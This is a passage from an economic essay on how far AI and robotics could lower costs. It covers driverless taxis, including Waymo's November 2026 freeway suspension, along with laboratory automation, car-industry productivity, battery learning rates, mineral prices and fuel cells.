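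Driving is a weak-link task, since a car that handles 99% of situations still needs a person for the rest. The remaining difficulties are mostly rare situations. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets. Carscoops reported that by the end of November the company had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet. Waymo had taken 11 years to get from its first project to public driverless rides, and six years after that it was still working on how its cars handle roadworks.

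AI has not made the car cheaper. A driverless car needs everything an ordinary car needs, plus cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and a powerful computer. These extras do get cheaper. Waymo's sixth-generation system, for example, has 13 cameras instead of the previous system's 29, and four lidars instead of five. But this only reduces how much the extras add to the car's price, and the body, motor, tyres and battery cost the same as before.

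The saving comes from removing the driver. Suppose a taxi driver costs $25 an hour and covers 15 miles in that time, or about $1.67 a mile. If the equipment that replaces the driver costs $50,000 and lasts 250,000 miles, it adds 20 cents a mile. A real operator also has to pay for remote staff, cleaning and depots, but the saving could still be large. Altman's argument applies here because labour is the main cost of a taxi ride. A company can make this saving only once. After that, the cost of a ride depends on the cost of the car, which falls at the rate cars improve.

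### What robots would have to do

In Benjamin Jones's model, AI that did every human task in a laboratory would speed up research at most ninefold if the equipment stayed the same. A larger speedup would require cheaper and faster furnaces, X-ray machines and battery testers. Besides choosing the next experiment, laboratory robots would have to reliably identify what they make, which the A-Lab did not do, and predict from short tests how a cell will behave after years of use. Someone would then have to produce the material by the tonne, which is a different problem from making a gram of it.

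Carmakers have used robots for spot-welding and spray-painting for decades, yet Jones and Tonetti put productivity growth since 1987 at 1.7% a year in the American motor vehicle industry, compared with 12.8% in computers. They estimate that at least 57% of the car industry's gain would have disappeared if it had automated no new tasks after 1987. Growth was slow despite automation because people still did many of the tasks. The estimate is rough. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to judge which tasks the industry had automated and when, and their results for most industries weaken considerably if the true pace of automation was half as fast as estimated.

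At a 20% learning rate, cumulative battery output would have to double about every eight months for prices to halve every two years, as in Altman's scenario. Between 1992 and 2016 it doubled about every 1.8 years. Even at Davidson and Hadshar's initial pace of one doubling a year, prices would fall by 20% a year, which is somewhat faster than the long-run 15% but well short of the 29% in Altman's scenario.

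Raw materials would set the limit soon after that. Davidson and Hadshar argue that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, because people find substitutes, use less or mine better. That is a good reason to expect enough lithium, but it doesn't mean that lithium will get cheap. Farmer and Lafond found that mineral prices have no long-term trend, even though machines replaced much of the human labour in mining over the past century. For prices to fall, robots would have to cut the cost of mining and refining faster than it rises as ores get harder to work. Earlier machines did not do this for most minerals.

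Fuel cells would gain less from cheap labour than from a catalyst that needed much less platinum and still worked after 25,000 hours. Platinum is a large part of their cost, and using robots for assembly would not lower its price. AI could plausibly help to find such a catalyst, but it would not solve the shortage of customers and hydrogen stations.
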